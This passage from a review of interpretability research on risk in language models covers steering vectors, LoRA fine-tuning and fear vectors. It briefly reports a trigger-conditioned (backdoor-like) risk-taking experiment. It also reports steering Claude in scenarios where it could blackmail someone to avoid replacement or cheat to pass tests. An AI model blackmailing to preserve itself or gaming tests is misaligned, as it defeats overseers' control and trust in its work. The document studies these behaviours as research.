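Here s is a fixed scale. Multiplying by A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and each number sets how much of one column of B to add. With a rank of 64, the addition can be any mixture of 64 directions, and the mixture can differ at every token. With a rank of 1, A reduces the input to a single number and B is a single vector, so the direction of the addition never changes. If the number is 3 at one token and 2.8 at the next, LoRA adds 3sB and then 2.8sB.

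### Nearly the same vector at every token

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B using LoRA with a rank of 64. They found that training LoRA on the MLP of a single layer worked as well as training it on every layer, if that layer was between about 20 and 30. The best was around layer 22.

They then ran a training question and an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet through the layer with and without LoRA, and subtracted one output from the other. The last 20 tokens of each text gave 40 difference vectors, and almost all of their 780 pairs had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value. LoRA had learned to add one direction at nearly every token, even in the passage with no choice to make, although it could have added a different mixture of 64 directions at each token.

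The absolute value hides the sign, so an adapter that pushed towards risk at some tokens and away from it at others could give the same result. To check whether a constant push was enough, the researchers turned the differences into a steering vector. They either took the main direction of the differences or scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged them. They set the vector's strength to the average amount that LoRA added.

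They also trained a vector directly, without LoRA. They froze all of the model's weights, added a random vector of length 1 to the MLP's output at the last token before the answer, and trained only that vector. It did at least as well as LoRA, both on the questions about the model's own attitude to risk and on new multiple-choice questions, where the LoRA-tuned model picked the intended option about 97% of the time.

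### The words the vector promotes

Comparing a vector with the output vector for each word in the vocabulary shows which words it would promote if later layers left it unchanged. For the vector extracted from the safety-trained model at layer 22, the top ten words include "cautious" and "cautions". Wang and colleagues found related words at many of the layers from 20 to 29. The directly trained vectors were harder to interpret, though they also promoted some words of this kind.

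The safety vector's match scores are low, at 0.07 to 0.08. A vector from another task, in which the model learned that a codename stood for Tokyo, scored almost as high, at 0.06 to 0.07, and its top matches were unrelated fragments. The evidence that the safety vector concerns safety therefore rests on the shared meaning of its top ten words, which is closer to reduction than to caution. Six of them mean "lower", "less" or "reduction" in various languages, and two mean caution. The other two are "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if".

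The vector may therefore partly represent smaller amounts. In questions like the one about memes, the risky option offers the biggest number, so a pull towards smaller numbers would produce safe choices. It would also lower a self-rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Kocielnik and colleagues found that, in unmodified models, vectors built from instructions to give large numbers, with no mention of risk, could shift answers to a personality questionnaire by amounts in the same range as vectors built from descriptions of people. Reversing the scale, so that 0 means completely risk-seeking, would test this explanation. However, a pull towards smaller numbers can't explain a one-word answer such as "safety".

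### How small the fine-tuning can be

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reduced the rank to 1 and trained a single layer. They used Gemma 2 9B for the risk task, where layer 19 worked best, and a 32B Qwen model for a task that fine-tunes the model to write insecure code. The table shows the share of answers in which the model correctly described what it had learned to do.

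| Change to the model | Risky decisions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32 in all layers | 100% | 82% |
| LoRA of rank 1 in one layer | 100% | 85% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 100% | 76% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% |

The original weight matrix in the trained part of the layer has about 51 million parameters. The rank-1 adapter has about 18,000, and the vector has 3,584.

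Finding a single direction was a discovery at rank 64, but at rank 1 the addition always lies along one direction. The rank-1 experiment does show that the amount added doesn't need to vary with the text, since a constant vector did just as well. The scores measure only how the models described themselves, not whether the vector reproduced the risky choices. Every method scored 100%, so the scores can't show which worked best.

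Bozoukov and colleagues also tested whether the risk vector makes a model better at describing itself in general. They trained the 32B Qwen model on two tasks, risk-taking and insecure code, and used the vectors from one task to steer the other. With the insecure-code vectors, only 10–11% of answers about risk matched the trained risk-taking, so the risk vector's effect is specific to its subject. The researchers describe the two tasks' vectors as nearly perpendicular, although their cosines ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, further from zero than expected for random vectors with that many dimensions. Removing the overlap had little effect, and the risk vectors still produced matching self-descriptions in at least 92% of answers. This result is informative because small overlaps can matter. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 5% of the length of one kind of steering vector, it lost 59% of its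 effect.

### Self-knowledge or a general push towards risk

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the self-descriptions as a form of introspection. On this view, the model must draw on its internal state to report a tendency that no text has described to it, and the success of a steering vector alone suggests that its reports come at least partly from introspection.

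A simpler explanation is that the vector makes everything to do with risk more prominent or more appealing. That would change the model's choices and its answers to questions containing the word "risk" without any self-examination. In early experiments on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers removed the word "you" from ten of the questions about the model's attitude, and the effect on the answers hardly changed. The vector also worked at roughly the same layers for questions about the model as for choices between options. Both results are what one would expect if the vector acts on the topic of risk and the model has no separate mechanism for knowing about itself.

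This explanation may not cover every case of self-description. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also cites an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option and found that it could report those weights accurately. A general push towards one topic wouldn't be enough to produce such reports, but the vector needs to do much less to make a model describe itself as "risk-seeking", which is a single word.

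### Whether the vector finds an existing concept of risk

Wang and colleagues offer a "fuzzy hypothesis" for these results. They suggest that the original model already represents the general concept, here risk or safety, and uses it in many tasks. Fine-tuning would then push the activations along the vector for that concept, which would explain why training on choices also changes self-descriptions.

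The directly trained vector is the best evidence for this hypothesis. Its training changed no weights, so that training couldn't have built new connections between choosing and self-description. The later layers of the original model must already have been able to turn the same added vector into both a risky choice and a description of itself as risk-taking. But this only shows how the model responds when the vector is added. In ordinary use, its activations might hardly vary along that direction, or the variation might not affect its choices.

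Another experiment in the same paper shows that a vector can do more than strengthen an existing concept. The researchers trained Gemma to take risks when the prompt contained a particular trigger and to play safe otherwise. A single vector was almost perfectly accurate on new questions, even though they added it whether or not the trigger was present. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to. If it makes the last token attend to the trigger, information from the trigger can push the answer towards risk. When the researchers restored the original model's attention queries (the vectors that determine where a token attends), the trigger stopped working.

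The original model is unlikely to have had a concept of taking risks only after that trigger. Training found a vector that worked through the model's attention to produce the required answers. It could have done something similar in the simpler task, so a trained vector's success isn't enough to show that it matches a concept the model already had. The words the extracted vector promotes and its effect on questions unlike those in training are better evidence. The models with triggers were worse than the original model at reporting their conditional behaviour, so the effect did not spread to their self-descriptions.

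The hypothesis also has to fit the results for unmodified models, in which the vectors that change self-descriptions are nearly perpendicular to those that change play. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model. But a trained vector leaves the network unchanged, so it can only act through links that already exist. The trained vector may be a mixture of the two kinds. When Kocielnik and colleagues blended a vector that changes play with one that changes self-descriptions, both moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-description part, play and self-description moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. One vector can therefore have both effects without representing a single concept.

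The tasks also differ. A question about memes describes a one-off hypothetical choice in words, much like an item on a risk questionnaire, whereas in the card and balloon games the model decides how many times to continue. The fine-tuned vector might change answers to meme questions and questionnaire items without affecting choices in the games. Adding the vector while the model plays one of those games would be a simple test.

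### Different seeds, different vectors

If fine-tuning found the model's own vector for a concept, repeated training should produce the same vector each time. Wang and colleagues tested this in a task where the model had to work out an unnamed mathematical function from examples. Five vectors trained from different random starting points had low cosines with one another. They also had very low cosines with the obvious candidate for the model's own vector, the difference between the activations for the function's real name and those for its codename.

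They do not report the same comparison between seeds for the risk task. In the early experiments, though, the directly trained safety vector had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the one extracted from LoRA. The cosine would be 0.5 if each vector were the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part with equal squared lengths. The two vectors may therefore share a substantial component, but either one alone would be a poor guide to it.

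Dissimilar vectors can have the same effect because the rest of the network doesn't respond equally to every direction. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of the first two numbers in an activation. Adding (1, 0, 5) then has exactly the same effect as adding (0, 1, −5), although the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so training doesn't favor either one. Training may also leave irrelevant numbers in the vector, since the researchers started from random vectors and didn't penalize length. Some of the difference between seeds could be left over from those starting vectors, and training from a zero vector would show how much.

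It is therefore misleading to call the vector from one training run "the" risk direction in a model. A successful run finds one of possibly many vectors that produce the same answers. Averaging the vectors from many runs would bring out whatever they share, and that shared component would be a better candidate for a concept in the original model.

### When one vector is not enough

The training questions in this line of work all teach a single rule, either to always take the riskier option or to always take the safer one. A constant added vector suits such a rule well. A specific degree of risk aversion is harder to learn because the model has to refuse some gambles and accept others.

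Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models towards a target of this kind. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used the same target, in which the utility of x dollars is:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with this utility values a coin toss for $100 at about $38, which is $12 below its expected value. It values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, which is $312 below. It should therefore prefer a sure $40 to the coin toss, but the second gamble to a sure $5. A vector that made every gamble somewhat less attractive would not necessarily produce such different discounts.

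Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on gambles with small prizes and tested it on gambles with astronomically large ones. Fine-tuning on example answers raised the share of safe choices from 2% to about 70%, but steering raised it only to 39%. The conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes the steering results as poor on Qwen and Gemma and better on Llama. The choice of vector may explain some of the gap, since a vector trained on the same answers might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all fine-tuning for risk amounts to adding a constant vector.

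Dhoot and colleagues reversed Betley's experiment, starting from a description and testing choices. They put a description of a risk-averse character in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained another copy to respond the same way without it. The training situations were open-ended and never included a menu of gambles with stated odds, yet the trained models became more risk-averse on such menus. This suggests that a model can connect a general description of risk aversion with particular choices. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, was too cautious on every gamble where the target character would be nearly indifferent, and it answered those questions without calculating. A constant push towards caution would have that effect, but the researchers did not examine the models' activations, so the cause is unknown.

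### Removing the vector from the original model

To test whether an unmodified model uses the fine-tuned vector to decide, researchers would need to remove that direction while the model chooses between ordinary gambles. Removing it could easily have little effect, even if adding the vector changes choices strongly. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B's choices between tasks with a preference vector, but when they removed its direction from the activations, 98–99% of the choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing random directions left only 75–96% unchanged, which is hard to explain because a random direction usually accounts for little of an activation. The researchers' simplest interpretation is that the model spreads the choice over many other directions and doesn't need this one.

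Gemma 2 9B would be a good model for the equivalent experiment on risk. Bozoukov and colleagues obtained their fine-tuned vector at layer 19, which is within the range of layers (16 to 21) where removing Lee and colleagues' betting direction lowered the unmodified model's bets. If removing the fine-tuned direction also lowered those bets, and removing other directions that account for as much of the activation did not, then the original model would already be using the direction learned in fine-tuning. The experiment should remove the direction by replacing the activation's component along it with that component's average value. Fine-tuning adds a constant, but the original model could use the direction only through its variation from one gamble to the next, which this replacement eliminates.

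Researchers would also need options with equal expected values but different spreads, in which the riskier option doesn't always contain the largest number. They should repeat the removal with vectors from several training runs. If removal changed the choices for only some vectors, the others would be steering the model through parts of the activation that it doesn't normally use to choose.

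## Fear vectors and cautious decisions

A model might turn down a gamble because something like fear makes it cautious in general, without using any variable specific to risk. Two 2026 studies tested this idea by adding a fear vector to a model's activations. In one, the vector made a small reasoning model less likely to accept gambles with stated odds. In the other, it made a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, much more likely to declare earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. Neither study removed the fear direction from an unsteered model, so neither shows that a model's ordinary caution depends on it.

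The idea comes from psychology. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in 2001 that fear makes people more cautious, while anger makes them take more risks. A 2020 meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues linked fear both to fewer risky decisions and to higher estimates of risk. These effects are different, because someone who overestimates the chance that a bridge will collapse may refuse to cross it but be as willing as anyone else to take a risk of a known size. The effect in people is disputed. In 2026, Dong and colleagues found that emotions unrelated to a choice did not significantly change financial risk-taking.

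### Fear by prompt and fear by vector

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced fear in two ways, mainly in Qwen3 4B, a small open reasoning model. In one, they prompted the model to pretend to be a frightened person who doesn't feel safe and keeps imagining the worst. In the other, they added a steering vector at every token in layers 25 and 26. They derived the vector from a probe on the model's activations for texts labelled by emotion.

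The two methods had different effects on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one example, the larger Qwen3 8B was offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow. Given the fear prompt, it reasoned that frightened people want security, applied that idea to the role it had been asked to play, and chose the $100. With the fear vector, it wrote "I'm shaking" and also chose the $100. Tak and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking".

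The second answer is hard to interpret, because the steered model misread the question as asking which option was worse. If it was naming the worse option, its answer favors waiting for the $105. The model also kept repeating the instructions and wrote that it was confused. This example used the highest steering strength in the range chosen for that model, so weaker steering may do less damage.

### How fear changed the choice between a gamble and a sure amount

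The main test offered a sure amount S, from $10 to $100, or a chance p of winning G dollars. The chances ranged from 30% to 70%, and the gamble's expected value was between 15% below and 15% above the sure amount. The researchers fitted the choices with:

P(gamble) = σ(τ·(pG − S) + b)

Here τ measures sensitivity to expected value, and b is a bias towards or away from gambling, regardless of the amounts. Without steering, Qwen3 4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more. With the fear prompt, it almost never gambled. With the fear vector, it gambled less than it did without steering, but still more often when the gamble was worth more.

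The model's refusal of every gamble under the fear vector could reflect only moderate risk aversion, because the best gamble in the test was worth only about 15% more than the sure amount. For example, a moderately risk-averse chooser who values x dollars at x^ρ, with ρ = 0.7, would value a coin toss for $100 at about $37 and would refuse every gamble in the test. Much better gambles, such as a 70% chance of $500 against a sure $50, would show whether the model was moderately cautious or had stopped comparing the options.

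Tak and colleagues also estimated how fear changed three other parts of the choice.

| Part of the choice | No steering | Fear prompt | Fear vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to expected value | Sharp switch when the gamble is worth more | Almost no gambling | Less gambling, but still more as its value rises |
| Weighting of probabilities | Close to the stated odds | Even high chances count for little | Low and moderate chances count for less |
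| Curvature of utility (ρ) | About 1 | Below 1, usually by a lot | Below 1, falling gradually as steering gets stronger |
| Loss aversion (λ) | About 1 | Refuses every gamble, so λ can't be estimated | Extra gain required before accepting any loss |

### One change described twice

The changes in probability weighting and utility may be the same change. When a gamble pays either G or nothing, a chooser who is indifferent between it and a sure S satisfies:

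S^ρ = w(p)·G^ρ

The function w(p) is the weight the chooser gives to a stated chance p. Suppose fear leads a model to value a 50% chance of $100 at $25. The model may be treating the 50% as if it were 25%, with ρ = 1. Or it may be using the stated 50% with ρ = 0.5, because 0.5 × √100 = √25. Indifference points from gambles of this kind can't separate the two explanations, however many gambles the test includes.

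A change in ρ alone would also produce the pattern seen under the fear vector. With ρ = 0.5, a 30% chance affects the indifference point as a 9% chance would for a risk-neutral chooser, and a 90% chance acts like 81%. Low chances therefore seem to lose most of their weight and high chances little, even though the chooser hasn't distorted any probabilities. Testing gambles with two different nonzero prizes would help to separate probability weighting from curvature. Until that is done, the safest description is that the fear vector lowered the value of gambles relative to sure amounts.

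### An entry fee for gambling

In the loss-aversion test, the model could accept or reject coin tosses with possible gains and losses each ranging from $5 to $14. The fear prompt made it reject all of them, even one that would gain $14 or lose $5, which is worth $4.50 on average. If loss aversion alone were responsible, the loss-aversion coefficient λ would have to be above 2.8, compared with about 2 in people.

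The fear vector had a different effect. It mainly made the model demand a fixed extra gain before it would risk any loss, which the researchers liken to an entry fee. They consider this consistent with greater sensitivity to losses, but a fixed fee reflects the general reluctance measured by the intercept β0, not loss aversion. The difference matters for choices like these, where the fee is an invented $3:

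| Gamble | Entry fee of $3, λ = 1 | No fee, λ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $7 or lose $5 | Reject | Reject |
| Gain $9 or lose $5 | Accept | Accept |
| Gain $13 or lose $9 | Accept | Reject |

A fixed penalty on gambling is closer to what one would expect from general fear, since it makes gambling itself less attractive. But a vector that favoured the word "reject" would have the same effect, and the test can't rule this out because avoiding risk always means rejecting a gamble. Some questions should describe a risk the model already faces, so that it has to accept an offer, such as insurance, to be safe.

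### How reliable the shifts are

Other models responded differently. Qwen3 8B gambled so rarely under the fear prompt that Tak and colleagues could not fit a utility curve. In Olmo 3 7B, another open reasoning model, the prompt changed the curve more clearly than the vector did. When models answered without reasoning first, their choices often barely depended on expected value. Some fitted coefficients implied that larger losses made a gamble more attractive, so a change in those coefficients would be weak evidence about the model's attitude to risk.

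Steering also made preferences less coherent. The researchers tested whether models kept the same preference when the options swapped order, avoided circular preferences, and met two other standard conditions of rational choice. Scores on these tests fell modestly under both kinds of steering, and further at higher strengths. A small part of the apparent change in risk attitude may therefore reflect inconsistency.

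The comparison with anger is the best evidence that the effect is specific to fear. Angry prompts made Qwen3 4B gamble more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount, and the anger and fear vectors also shifted choices in the directions seen in people. The caution is therefore not a general effect of emotional steering. But the prompted model may only be repeating psychological findings about anger and fear, as Yechiam and Tarabeih's mimicry account would predict. The vectors are less open to this objection because they shift choices without an instruction to act out a particular emotion.

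### A fear vector for inspecting buildings

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, took a fear vector from one task and applied it to another that has no gambles or payoffs. The model was Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which graded buildings from photographs taken after earthquakes. Green means that a building has passed inspection, yellow means restricted use and red means unsafe. The model worked in two stages:

1. In the perception stage, it looked at the photographs and wrote a report on the building's construction and damage.
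2. In the reasoning stage, it read the report together with three similar past cases and relevant inspection rules, and chose a grade.

Zhou built the fear vector from photographs of everyday scenes that people had labelled by emotion, subtracting the average activation on neutral scenes from the average on frightening ones in layers 22 to 24. A vector that detected rubble would also make the model grade more buildings as unsafe, so Zhou first removed pictures of disasters, damaged buildings, war and similar subjects. This eliminated 45% of the frightening photographs. Zhou fixed the vector and set its strength to half the average difference between frightening and neutral scenes before applying it to the test buildings.

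However, the screening doesn't separate fear from danger. Photographs that people label as frightening usually show something threatening, so the vector may represent danger in the picture rather than an emotional state. It would then represent risk in the everyday sense, as a property of the situation shown.

### Signal detection theory

The test set had 65 buildings, of which 37 were unsafe. Without steering, the model graded only 10 of those 37 as red, a recall of 27.0%, but it graded none of the other 28 as red. It might have been poor at recognising damage, or it might have required very strong evidence before calling a building unsafe. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, has a separate measure for each.

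The theory assumes that each building produces some amount of evidence of danger. Unsafe buildings tend to produce more than safe ones, but the amounts overlap. The observer says "unsafe" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two groups' average amounts of evidence, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the observer needs a lot of evidence before saying "unsafe".

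Both measures come from the hit rate H, the share of unsafe buildings graded red, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of other buildings graded red:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. It is infinite for a proportion of zero, which is a problem here because the model made no false alarms. The usual log-linear correction adds 0.5 to each count of red grades and 1 to each total:

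H = (10 + 0.5) / (37 + 1) = 0.276, so z(H) = −0.594

F = (0 + 0.5) / (28 + 1) = 0.017, so z(F) = −2.114

This gives d′ = −0.594 + 2.114 = 1.52 and c = −½ × (−0.594 − 2.114) = 1.35. The model could tell unsafe buildings from others moderately well, but its threshold for calling one unsafe was very high. By the same theory, evidence right at the threshold was about eight times as likely for an unsafe building as for any other.

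### What the fear vector changed

Adding the fear vector raised recall from 27.0% to 75.7%. The table shows the number of red grades behind the main results. Both measures use the correction.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings graded red (of 37) | Other buildings graded red (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear vector added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear vector subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
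| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The criterion fell by 1.515, and d′ fell by 0.493. The steered model caught 18 more unsafe buildings but also wrongly called 10 safe ones unsafe, so the vector made it more likely to call buildings unsafe but no better at identifying the unsafe ones. In signal detection theory, a lower criterion is called "liberal", although an engineer would call the same change cautious.

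Adding and subtracting the fear vector also had opposite effects on recall, unlike the direction that Walsh and Barkett tested on bets. Subtracting it eliminated the red grades. The d′ of −0.11 in that row comes entirely from the correction and has no meaning, because grades that are never red don't show how well the model separates the two groups. Another version of the pipeline, with no worked examples in its prompt, also gave no red grades and had exactly the same d′ and c.

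The fall in d′ from 1.52 to 1.03 is also fragile. If the unsteered model had made a single false alarm, its d′ would have been 1.03 as well, but the criterion would still have changed by about −1.27. The test set is therefore large enough to show a big shift in the criterion but too small to show whether steering reduced sensitivity.

### How specific the effect was

A random vector of the same length as the fear vector raised recall by 5.4 percentage points, or two buildings (not statistically significant, p = 0.46). A happiness vector, built the same way as the fear vector and added at the same strength, raised it by one building (p = 0.84). The fear vector's effect therefore depends on its direction, and not just any emotion's direction will produce it.

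The random control is more limited than these figures suggest. Zhou tested one random vector at the strength used for the main result. It changed the criterion by −0.45, almost a third of the fear vector's effect, although this estimate depends heavily on two false alarms. Zhou also tested five random vectors at twice the strength. The largest increase in recall from any of them was 10.8 points, compared with 62.2 for the fear vector. With five random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so this comparison could not reach statistical significance, however large the difference.

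Zhou planned a comparison with sadness, which would have shown whether any negative emotion has the same effect. But every sadness vector with a positive strength made the model label nearly all the emotional photographs as sad, so none was usable. The result could therefore reflect threat, unpleasantness or both.

Zhou also compared steering with the simpler method of lowering the threshold on the model's own probability for "red". With the threshold set to give 38 red grades, as many as the steered model gave, this method had a d′ of 0.53, about half that of steering. But the difference comes from only three buildings. Lowering the threshold caught 25 unsafe buildings with 13 false alarms, while steering caught 28 with 10. A larger test set could easily narrow or reverse steering's advantage.

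### Seeing more danger or needing less evidence

Zhou concludes that the fear vector made the model more willing to act on evidence it already had. Signal detection theory alone can't establish this, because it can't distinguish a change in how much risk the model perceives from a change in how much it will accept. If steering made every building look 1.5 standard deviations more dangerous and the model kept its old threshold, hits and false alarms would change exactly as if the threshold had dropped by the same amount.

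Steering each stage separately gives better evidence. The model caught 17 more unsafe buildings when Zhou steered only the perception stage, compared with 18 more when Zhou steered both stages. When Zhou steered only the reasoning stage, keeping the same report, past cases and rules as before, the model caught one more. The vector therefore acted mainly by changing the report that the unsteered model later read. This counts against the idea that the vector lowered the amount of evidence the model needed to choose a grade.

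But the reasoning stage may not have been a fair test of willingness. The vector came from activations on photographs, and the reasoning stage contains only text, so the vector may not represent the same thing there. The test also counted only changed grades. If the model was already very confident in its grade, steering could have moved its probabilities without changing any answers. Zhou recorded the probability of each grade, and comparing those probabilities would be a more sensitive test.

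The average severity score in the reports rose from 5.02 to 6.57 when Zhou added the vector, but it also rose, from 5.31 to 6.60, when Zhou subtracted it, even though the grades moved in opposite directions. Agreement about the type of construction fell to 27 of 65 buildings. Fear should not affect whether a report describes a building as wood or brick, so the vector also disturbed parts of the description unrelated to danger. These comparisons are rough because only about half of the reports followed the required format.

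The past cases may have amplified the change. The pipeline selects them mainly by how similar their text is to the report, so alarming language in the report could lead it to select more cases of unsafe buildings, which would push the model towards a red grade. Pairing each steered report with the past cases selected for the unsteered one would show how much of the effect came from the change in selected cases.

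### Neurons for recognising emotion

Zhou also looked for individual neurons (single numbers inside an MLP) that respond to fear. Setting 256 of them to zero lowered the model's recall for frightening photographs by 12.9 percentage points and hardly affected its recognition of other emotions. Zeroing random neurons, equally active neurons or neurons chosen using shuffled labels had much smaller effects. Each control had 20 versions, so the evidence that the model uses these neurons to recognise fear is fairly strong.

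The same neurons accounted for none of the effect on buildings. Doubling their activations raised recall by one building, and so did setting them to zero, a change no larger than chance would explain. Only one of them was also among the neurons that best separated unsafe buildings from others, and chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1.15.

The name "fear neuron" can mislead, because such a neuron can be necessary for recognising fear in a photograph without making the model cautious. The comparison between these neurons and the fear vector is not quite even, since only 51 of the 256 neurons were in the three layers where Zhou added the vector. Zhou calls the layers, neurons and vector together a "circuit", but did not trace any connections between them and names activation patching as the next step.

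Removing the neurons did not reduce the number of red grades, which suggests that the unsteered model did not rely on them to grade buildings as unsafe. The distributed direction might still matter, but Zhou only added and subtracted it and did not test its removal.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied emotion concepts in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They extracted vectors for many emotions by comparing average activations and checked which words each vector promoted.

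In one test, a user told Claude how much of a painkiller they had taken, and the researchers raised the dose from safe to life-threatening. As the dose increased, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number changed, so alarming vocabulary can't explain the result. The natural check is a scenario in which a larger number means less danger, such as the distance to a wildfire. If the "afraid" vector tracks danger and not just the size of the number, it should become less active as the distance grows.

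The researchers tested how emotion vectors affect behaviour by steering Claude in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and in programming tasks where it could cheat to pass the tests. Adding a "desperate" vector made blackmail and cheating more common, and adding a "calm" vector made them less common. Emotion vectors also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

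These choices matter more than small hypothetical bets, but they are weaker evidence about how the model handles risk. Blackmail is both risky and wrong, so a calmer model might refuse for either reason. The scenarios don't state the odds of success or the consequences of failure, so they can't show whether steering changed how Claude weighed them.

Desperation led to more drastic action even though it is a form of distress, which counts against a simple scale on which distress makes a model cautious and calm makes it bold. If emotion vectors influence caution, the effect depends on the particular emotion, as the opposite effects of fear and anger on gambles also suggest.

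### Telling judged risk, willingness and tone apart

A fear vector could raise a model's estimate of danger, make it less willing to take a risk of a given size, or only change the tone of its writing. Steering the same model with the same vector in three tasks would help separate these effects.

| If fear changes | Estimated chance of harm | Choices when the odds are stated | Decisions about a fixed neutral report |
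|---|---|---|---|
| Judged risk | Rises | Little change | May become more cautious |
| Willingness to take risks | No change | Become safer | Become more cautious |
| Tone only | No change | No change | No change |

In the first task, the model would estimate an unknown probability, such as the chance that a building will collapse. In the second, it would choose between gambles with equal expected values but different spreads, with the odds given in the prompt. In the third, it would read a report written without steering and decide what to do. Asking for an estimate as well as a decision in the third task would separate the first two explanations. The model's willingness to take risks has changed if it orders an evacuation at a 10% estimated chance of collapse when it previously waited for 30%. If it still waits for 30% but gives more buildings that estimate, its judgement of risk has changed.

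By this standard, the two steering studies support different explanations. Tak and colleagues stated the odds and still found safer choices, which suggests that steering changed the model's willingness to take risks. Zhou found almost no effect with a fixed report, which suggests that steering changed how the model perceived the buildings. Both could be right, since the models, vectors and tasks all differed.

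Tone is harder to isolate because a language model's output becomes part of its input. If steering makes a reasoning model write "I'm shaking", that phrase may lead to a cautious choice even if the vector has no other effect. To test this, researchers could have an unsteered model rewrite the steered reasoning or building report in neutral language, keeping every fact and number but leaving out the decision. Another unsteered model would then decide from the rewritten text. If the decision was no longer cautious, tone was probably responsible for the caution.

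Researchers would also need to check that the steered model still interprets the question correctly. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated texts produced with emotion vectors. Steering strength had a much larger effect on how comprehensible the texts were (effect size 0.488) than on how much fear people saw in them (0.113). A steered model might choose the safe option because it misread the gamble, so researchers should also have it state the payoffs and probabilities of each option.

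None of these tests would show whether a model's ordinary caution comes from general fear or from something specific to risk. To test this, again in Gemma 2 9B, researchers could build a fear vector for the layers where Lee and colleagues steered the model's bets, and subtract the part that lies along their betting direction. If the remainder still made Gemma bet less, fear could make it cautious without relying on that direction. Researchers could then remove the fear direction from the unsteered model. If Gemma's bets rose by more than in matched controls, its ordinary caution would depend partly on fear. If its bets did not change, adding the fear vector could still make Gemma cautious, but fear would not be the usual reason for its caution.

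## What the experiments have in common and how far their causal tests reach

The experiments looked for different things under the name of risk, and they found their directions and features in different ways.

| Experiment | Model | What "risk" meant | Source of the direction or features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Errors in expected reward | Features that matched a Q-learner's errors |
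| Xu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B | Chance of a correct answer | Inputs with the largest weights in a probe |
| Liu and Liu | Qwen 3.5 9B | Danger described in a filing | Features active on sentences about risk |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Financial risk as a topic | A feature's label |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Appeal of a gamble | Regression on the model's choices |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Four models | Readiness to take chances | Descriptions, instructions and choices |
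| Lee and colleagues, first version | Llama 3.1 8B | Going bankrupt | Features that separated lost games from stopped ones |
| Lee and colleagues, revised | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Size of the bet | Bold bets minus cautious bets |
| Wang, Engels and colleagues; Bozoukov and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B; Gemma 2 9B | A learned preference for risky options | Fine-tuning |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Fear | Probe on emotional texts |
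| Zhou | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Fear | Frightening photographs minus neutral ones |

The next table shows how these directions and features did in each test. A dash means that the researchers reported no such test.

| Experiment | Decoding | Steering | Removal | Patching | Random controls | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan | Passed | Changed later features | Passed | – | Weak | – |
| Xu | Passed | – | Passed, with heavy damage | – | Passed | Passed |
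| Liu and Liu | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed for features, passed for the running summary | Used throughout | – |
| Chen | By label | Passed | – | – | – | New wordings only |
| Zhu | Used to build the vector | Passed | – | – | – | Passed on risk ratings |
| Kocielnik | – | Passed | – | – | Passed | Mostly failed |
| Lee, first version | Passed | – | – | Passed, but noisy | – | – |
| Lee, revised | Weak | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed for steering | Mixed |
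| Wang, Engels; Bozoukov | – | Passed | – | – | – | Passed on self-descriptions |
| Tak | Passed for emotion | Passed | – | – | Anger vector instead | Passed on gambles |
| Zhou | – | Passed | Failed for neurons | – | Passed, few vectors | Passed on buildings |

### Where the results agree and differ

Decoding nearly always succeeds, so it does little to distinguish the experiments. The origin of a direction is a better guide to whether it will change choices. Directions built from a model's own choices usually changed them, although Lee and colleagues' readout from 200 sparse features did not. Directions built from language about risk usually failed to change choices, including the word-based vector of Zhu and colleagues and the disclosure features of Liu and Liu. Chen and colleagues' "financial risk" feature is an exception, but their prompts described the options as more or less risky.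 The fear vectors, which also changed choices, are a larger exception because they came from texts and photographs unrelated to gambles or earthquakes.

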